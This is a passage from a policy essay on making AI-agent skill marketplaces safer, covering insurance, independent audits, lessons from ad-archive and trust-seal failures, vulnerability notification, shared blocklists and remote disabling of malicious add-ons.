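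Insurance also gives operators a reason to vet skills, but only if the insurer can observe the vetting and charge less for it. To cover an unchecked skill, an insurer would have to charge at least the $16 of expected harm. Review at skill-vetter's error rates would cut that expected harm to about $1.12. An operator that spent $1.61 on review would therefore pay $2.73 in total for review and insurance, before the insurer's own costs, and save more than $13 per skill. If every operator paid the same premium, vetting would not lower an operator's premium, so insurance would give it no reason to vet.

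Even $2.73 per skill comes to about $3.4 million for a catalogue of 1.24 million skills. A volunteer registry could not pay that, but the companies whose commercial agents use its listings could. The EU directive similarly exempts hobbyists and holds manufacturers that use their code responsible. This approach leaves a gap when the agent is also free, as OpenClaw is. A common fund could cover some victims in such cases, and the directive already lets governments create these funds, preferably without public money, for people who cannot recover from anyone else.

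Large simultaneous losses would be difficult to insure. AIR's harmless test skill reached 26,000 agents, and a thief who took $1,000 through each agent would have caused $26 million in losses from one listing. Insurers would probably respond with low coverage limits or exclusions.

Refunds would attract fraud too. Someone could list a malicious skill, install it on a friend's computer, and have the friend falsely claim a refund from the operator for stolen money. Limiting the size of each claim and requiring proof of where the money went would reduce this fraud but would also delay refunds to honest victims. Making users bear perhaps the first $50 of each loss would leave them a small reason to be careful.

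## Independent audits, public data and removal of installed add-ons

A safe harbour or a negligence rule rewards careful vetting only if someone outside the marketplace can tell whether the vetting works. Platforms prefer to publish how much they remove, as Meta did in its reply to the European Commission's finding on scam ads. That number can rise because a platform gets better at catching fraud or because it attracts more of it.

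Suppose two marketplaces each deliver a million installs in a month.

| | Marketplace A | Marketplace B |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills listed | 1,000 | 20 |
| Malicious skills removed | 950 | 10 |
| Installs of those skills before removal | 9,500 | 500 |
| Installs of the malicious skills that stayed up | 20,000 | 500 |
| Malicious share of all installs | 2.95% | 0.1% |

Marketplace A's users were almost 30 times as likely as B's to install something malicious, even though A could announce 950 removals and a 95% success rate, compared with B's 10 removals and 50%. This was partly because the 50 malicious skills A missed were popular. Neither operator would know the figures in the fourth row, because it hasn't found the skills they refer to, so an auditor would have to estimate them.

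### What an auditor could measure

An auditor can estimate the malicious share of installs by drawing a random sample of installs, in which popular skills are more likely to appear. Confiant's count of ad impressions works similarly.

The sample has to be large. If 0.16% of installs are malicious, a sample of 1,000 would contain one or two, too few for a useful estimate. A sample of 10,000 would contain about 16, enough to put the true share between roughly 0.09% and 0.26%. At $25 a review, 10,000 reviews would cost $250,000, but the audit would cost less because popular skills would appear repeatedly and need only one review each.

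Reviewers also miss attacks they don't recognise. An auditor could therefore submit harmless imitations of known attacks and count how many pass, as AIR did in June 2026, but with the operator's agreement to withdraw them before anyone installs them.

The median time from report to removal can also hide slow removals. If an operator removes 95 of 100 reported skills within a day and leaves the other five up for two months, its median is still less than a day. Counting installs after a report would expose such delays, including the one on ClawHub involving the skill that JFrog had warned about.

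The useful measure of repeat offending is the share of removed skills whose authors had already had another skill removed. The auditor has to link accounts through shared code, servers or payment details, because a banned author who returns under a new name would otherwise be counted as a first offender.

An operator could improve all these figures by deleting every doubtful skill, so an auditor also needs to measure wrongful removals. Reviewing a random sample of removals would work better than counting successful appeals, since a hobbyist may give up without appealing. The operator shouldn't know in advance what the auditor will sample, or it could prepare for the audit, as Meta did for searches by Japanese officials.

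### Audits of the largest platforms

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Under the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, the auditor can't have sold related services to the platform in the previous 12 months, and can't audit it for more than 10 years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. If the opinion is less than positive, the platform has a month to set out what it will change and explain why it rejected any recommendations.

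*Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) examines the first 19 audits, published in late 2024. Auditors found material errors in nearly every platform's transparency reports, which is a gain because outsiders previously could not verify those reports. But most auditors relied heavily on the platforms' own documents, and few compared the reports with the EU's public database of moderation decisions.

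The audit rules don't define a material error and leave room for platforms to set their own benchmarks. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists these benchmarks among the audits' useful disclosures. Outsiders can now see how lenient a platform's benchmarks are.

Auditors and regulators can also disagree. FTI Consulting, which audited X, concluded that the company gave researchers the access to public data that the law requires. The European Commission had already made preliminary charges that it did not. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for this and other failures, including an opaque ad archive (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

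The overall audit grades are not very informative. In the second round, 19 platforms received negative opinions, one a positive opinion and one a positive opinion with comments, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Google (2025) objected that its services had met 94% of the audited obligations, but that a single failure makes the whole opinion negative. The objection is fair, because a platform that documents its work badly gets the same grade as one that ignores complaints.

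The findings on particular duties are more useful. KPMG, one of the auditors, reports that 43% of the audits reached a negative conclusion on whether platforms promptly told people their decisions about reported content. But these audits test compliance with legal duties, so a platform could pass without anyone estimating how many scam ads its users see.

### Archives with missing ads

Article 39 of the same law requires the largest platforms to keep a public, searchable archive of ads that shows who paid for each one, when it ran, how it was targeted and how many people it reached. *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026), a policy brief from the Austrian institute ÖIAT, compares the archives of Meta, TikTok, Google and Snapchat. None fully complied, although Meta's came closest.

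Google's ad archive lets people search by advertiser name or web address, and Snapchat's only by exact username. People can't find ads that promise "guaranteed returns" in either archive unless they already know who placed them or, in Google's, the web address. TikTok's archive allowed keyword searches but often missed obvious results and left out the link that an ad led to. The names of the people behind an ad were whatever the advertiser had typed in.

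ÖIAT's testers also searched the ad archives for ads they had seen in their own feeds. They couldn't find most of the Snapchat ads, and some ads they had found in Meta's archive later disappeared from it. An archive that loses ads is particularly weak evidence about fraud, because the missing ads may be the fraudulent ones. ÖIAT recommends regularly comparing the ads people see with those in the archives.

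Enforcement has been slow. TikTok promised the Commission in December 2025 to fix its archive in stages over two to twelve months, but ÖIAT found none of the changes in place by April 2026. The Commission accepted X's plan for its archive in July 2026 and gave the company six months to carry it out before an external audit. A board of national regulators had judged the audit measures insufficient, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026).

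Outsiders can still collect evidence without a good archive. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, gathered evidence in 13 countries between December 2025 and March 2026 and found that financial scams were widespread on Meta, TikTok and Google.

### Certificates that cover less than customers expect

The ad industry also certifies its own members. The Trustworthy Accountability Group, for example, gives companies an anti-malware certificate if they follow procedures such as scanning ads. The certificate doesn't show what share of a company's ads are malicious.

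A dispute over bots shows how much a certificate can fail to cover. Advertisers pay verification firms such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) to keep their ads from being wasted on bots. In March 2025, Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* reported on three sets of records from bots that visit websites for harmless purposes, such as archiving. Some of these bots identify themselves, which should make them the easiest to avoid.

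Ads from thousands of brands reached bots over at least five years. US Navy ads went to self-declared bots in Google's data centres even though the ads' code referred to a DoubleVerify bot-avoidance service. An IAS tool labelled declared bots as human 17% of the time, and other bots in the sample 77% of the time. Some bots received ads even when the tool recognised them. Ad buyers quoted in AdExchanger's *Adalytics* pointed out that they pay the verification firms for this filtering whether or not it works.

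DoubleVerify and IAS had accreditations from the Media Rating Council, an industry body that oversees audits of ad measurement. In *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025), the council said that it requires firms to remove bots from the count after an ad has run, but not to block the ad beforehand. It discourages blocking in some cases because fraudsters can use it to learn how the detection works. IAS's pre-auction filter had no accreditation. DoubleVerify's did, but the audit covered whether its lists of bots were accurate and available, and the ad platforms decided whether to use them.

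An advertiser could easily have assumed that "accredited" meant its ads would not be shown to bots. A badge on an AI skill could mislead in the same way if it means only that one version passed a virus scan but users assume it covers every update.

DoubleVerify calls the Adalytics report inaccurate and misleading, and sued over it. The company says it caught the bot views it could trace and either took them off customers' bills or flagged them for refunds. It also says at least 62 of the 115 screenshots presented as its customers' ads had no apparent connection to the company. In April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland expressed some scepticism but let most of the claims go ahead (Tushnet, 2026, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor's disparagement claims against competitor*).

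The court has not decided who is right. Adalytics sells a competing service and, according to DoubleVerify, sent a draft to journalists without asking DoubleVerify for comment. Still, a researcher with less money might decide not to publish a correct finding when threatened with a similar lawsuit. If the law relies on outsiders to test marketplaces, it should protect those who act in good faith and who give the operator a chance to respond before publication.

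### Why worse websites had more trust seals

In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Edelman (2009) tested whether sites with the seal deserved more trust in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*. He used data from SiteAdvisor, a company he advised, whose software visited about half a million popular sites. The software gave each site a separate email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed the site's downloads on test computers to look for spyware.

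Of 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) failed, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman accounted for popularity and type of site, and when he compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms.

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy).

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so seeing the seal should have slightly lowered a visitor's trust in a site.

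The explanation is adverse selection, which means that an offer attracts mostly the people it is least meant for. Suppose a badge costs $500 and brings an AI skill 1,000 extra installs. A thief who makes $2 per install gains $1,500, while the honest author of a free skill loses $500. Unless the certifier can tell the two apart, the thief is more likely to buy the badge.

TRUSTe had little reason to be stricter, because it earned up to $7,999 a year from each site it certified and nothing from those it refused. It relied largely on sites' descriptions of their own practices. It received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. None of the 28 sites it had certified by January 1998 failed Edelman's test, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Edelman applied recent test results to the old membership lists, so these figures assume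 that sites didn't change much over time.

TRUSTe (2006) disputed the study, saying that 12% of applicants did not earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes before certification. Even if both statements were true, certified sites could still be worse than average if enough bad sites applied. A stronger objection is that SiteAdvisor tested for things TRUSTe didn't regulate. A site could send people excessive email and still follow TRUSTe's privacy rules, although visitors probably didn't make that distinction.

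A rival seal, BBBOnLine, checked applicants more closely. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample (1%) failed, though chance could explain the low rate. But its approvals were slow, it reported only 631 certificates, and it later stopped taking applications. A marketplace with a million skills would face the same trade-off between careful certification and scale. Edelman suggests publishing complaints about certified sites and making certifiers liable for their worst mistakes if they fail to take reasonable care.

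### Who should choose and pay the auditor

TRUSTe's customers could avoid a strict certifier by not renewing. Platforms have a similar option under the Digital Services Act because each hires its own auditor. Under the detailed audit rules on EUR-Lex, the platform itself should also make sure its auditor meets the independence conditions.

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) describes how X used this freedom. FTI, X's first auditor, had disagreed with the Commission about researchers' access, but it was the only auditor in the first round to find that a platform had failed in its duties to assess and reduce risks. X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on those duties and hired another firm, BDO, for the next audit. BDO gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was investigating.

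BDO was following guidance from an industry group that also includes EY, Deloitte and KPMG, the firms that carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The group argues that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Because of this approach, auditors in the first round said least about the platforms that most concerned the Commission. Facebook and Instagram received no opinion on their duties to assess and reduce risks, and the Commission's later finding on scam ads concerned the same kind of duty.

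The Counter Extremism Project's *Proposed Digital Services Act* (2021) recommended paying auditors from an industry-wide fund and rotating them every few years. The final Act limits how long an auditor can stay but has no such fund. Rotation alone doesn't help much if the platform picks the replacement, as X did.

Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement for auditing polluting factories in Gujarat, India, and published the results in 2013. The factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported pollution just under the legal limit. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other staff recheck their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. The results also may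 not carry over fully to audits of add-ons, because malware is harder to measure than smoke.

A regulator could assign each agent marketplace an auditor and charge operators according to their number of installs. A fund run by the operators would be weaker, because they might all prefer a lenient auditor. Volunteer registries couldn't pay much, so most of the money would have to come from companies whose agents use their listings.

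### An experiment in reporting problems

Outsiders who find a problem still have to get someone to fix it. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain*, Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2024) notified companies over nine months about "dark pooling", in which unrelated websites share one seller's identifier. A disinformation site can use this to pass off its ad space as a reputable newspaper's. Dark pooling is a way to cheat advertisers and doesn't involve malware, but fixing it often requires several companies to cooperate.

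The researchers identified about 2,900 websites, ad networks and advertisers and randomly divided each group into thirds. One third received an email from academics, another received one in the name of the activist group Check My Ads, and the last received nothing until the end. About 1,500 recipients opened the message, and 14% of those replied, mostly with what looked like form letters. Only 68 engaged with the content.

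The researchers then compared each notified organisation with a similar one that had received no message.

| Recipient | Substantive replies | Improved more than its match | Average change relative to matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 3.5% | 54.0% | 2.9 more problem sites using their identifiers |
| Ad networks | 4.2% | 81.6% | 0.7 fewer shared identifiers |
| Advertisers | 2.9% | 72.6% | 0.7 more shared identifiers |

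Vekaria and colleagues conclude that notices work, especially when sent to ad networks. The last column is a reason for caution, because about half the recipients would do better than their match by chance even if the notices had no effect, and the websites' 54% is barely above that. The average website and advertiser did slightly worse than their matches. The result for networks is the most convincing, but their average improvement was small.

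Networks probably responded best because they assign the identifiers and can change them without anyone's help. One network insisted that the report was wrong, then within hours updated its public file to show that it no longer worked with the site. A small website, by contrast, deleted the suspect lines from its own file but didn't know how to reach the other companies. Reports about malicious add-ons should likewise go first to whoever can block the add-ons, usually the marketplace operator and the agent developer.

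### Removal logs and shared blocklists

Researchers who study open skill catalogues have better access than those who study ads, because anyone can download the skills. But they lack information that only the operator has, such as how many different people installed a skill, who complained and which accounts belong together. They also can't inspect the code of a remote tool server, which stays on its author's computer.

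A public removal log could fill some of these gaps. For each removed version, it would give the author's account, the reason, the number of installs, the dates of listing, first report and removal, and the result of any appeal. It would also include the file's fingerprint, a short code computed from its contents that lets others recognise an exact copy. Readers could then check how Antiy's count of 1,184 malicious packages on ClawHub relates to Koi's count of 824. The operator could share the malicious files only with vetted researchers, so that the log doesn't become a source of working malware.

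Catalogues offered parts of this in late 2026. ClawHub shows security results for its listings, and researchers have collected them in bulk. The MCP Registry marks a removed server as deleted but keeps the entry in its public data so that other catalogues can drop their copies. No major catalogue appears to publish how long its removals take or what share of installs were malicious.

A shared blocklist would pass a warning from one catalogue to the rest, which matters more now that the same skill can run in several companies' agents. The list should include the servers that malicious skills contact as well as file fingerprints, because changing one letter of a file is enough to produce a new fingerprint. An automatic check against the list would probably have caught the later ClawHub skill that reused a server from the January campaign.

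A mistake on a shared list could remove an honest author from every catalogue at once. Each entry therefore needs evidence, a named organisation responsible for it and a quick way to appeal.

Incident reporting would help keep the list current. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has a 24-hour reporting rule for manufacturers, which may not cover catalogues that only list other people's skills. A similar deadline for catalogues could start when they confirm that a skill is malicious.

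### Switching off installed copies

If a malicious skill gains 1,000 users a day and the marketplace removes it after ten days, the removal prevents new installs but leaves the first 10,000 users' copies in place. As with the copied skills on skills.sh, those users have to delete the copies themselves.

The agent could do this for them. At startup and every few hours, it would download a signed list of malicious versions and compare it with what the user has installed. If it found a match, it would stop loading the skill, tell the user why and keep the files as evidence. The warning should also list the passwords to change and the scheduled tasks or memory entries to check, because disabling a skill doesn't undo what it has already done.

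Who can remove an installed add-on depends on how the marketplace is organised. OpenAI runs both the plugin directory and ChatGPT, so it can cut off a remote tool for every ChatGPT user at once. A catalogue such as skills.sh supplies many companies' agents, so removal depends on each agent checking a list of withdrawn skills. That check might miss a skill that someone copied by hand and changed by a few words.

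Other software companies have used remote removal for good and bad reasons. In 2011 Google deleted malicious apps from Android phones after removing them from its store. Amazon had used the same kind of power in 2009 to delete copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles because the seller didn't have the rights to the book. In 2019 Mozilla accidentally disabled most Firefox add-ons worldwide by letting a security certificate expire.

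An off switch for AI add-ons could do more damage than any of these if businesses come to depend on agents for payments or customer service. The company that controls the switch could disable a competitor's add-on and call it unsafe. A government could order the company to block a tool used by journalists, and an attacker who stole the signing key could switch off security software.

Requiring a second organisation to approve each shutdown would reduce these risks but give thieves more time. One compromise is to let the operator suspend an add-on for up to 72 hours without outside approval, but require approval for anything longer. The operator would have to record every suspension in the public log, and businesses could override a suspension at their own risk.
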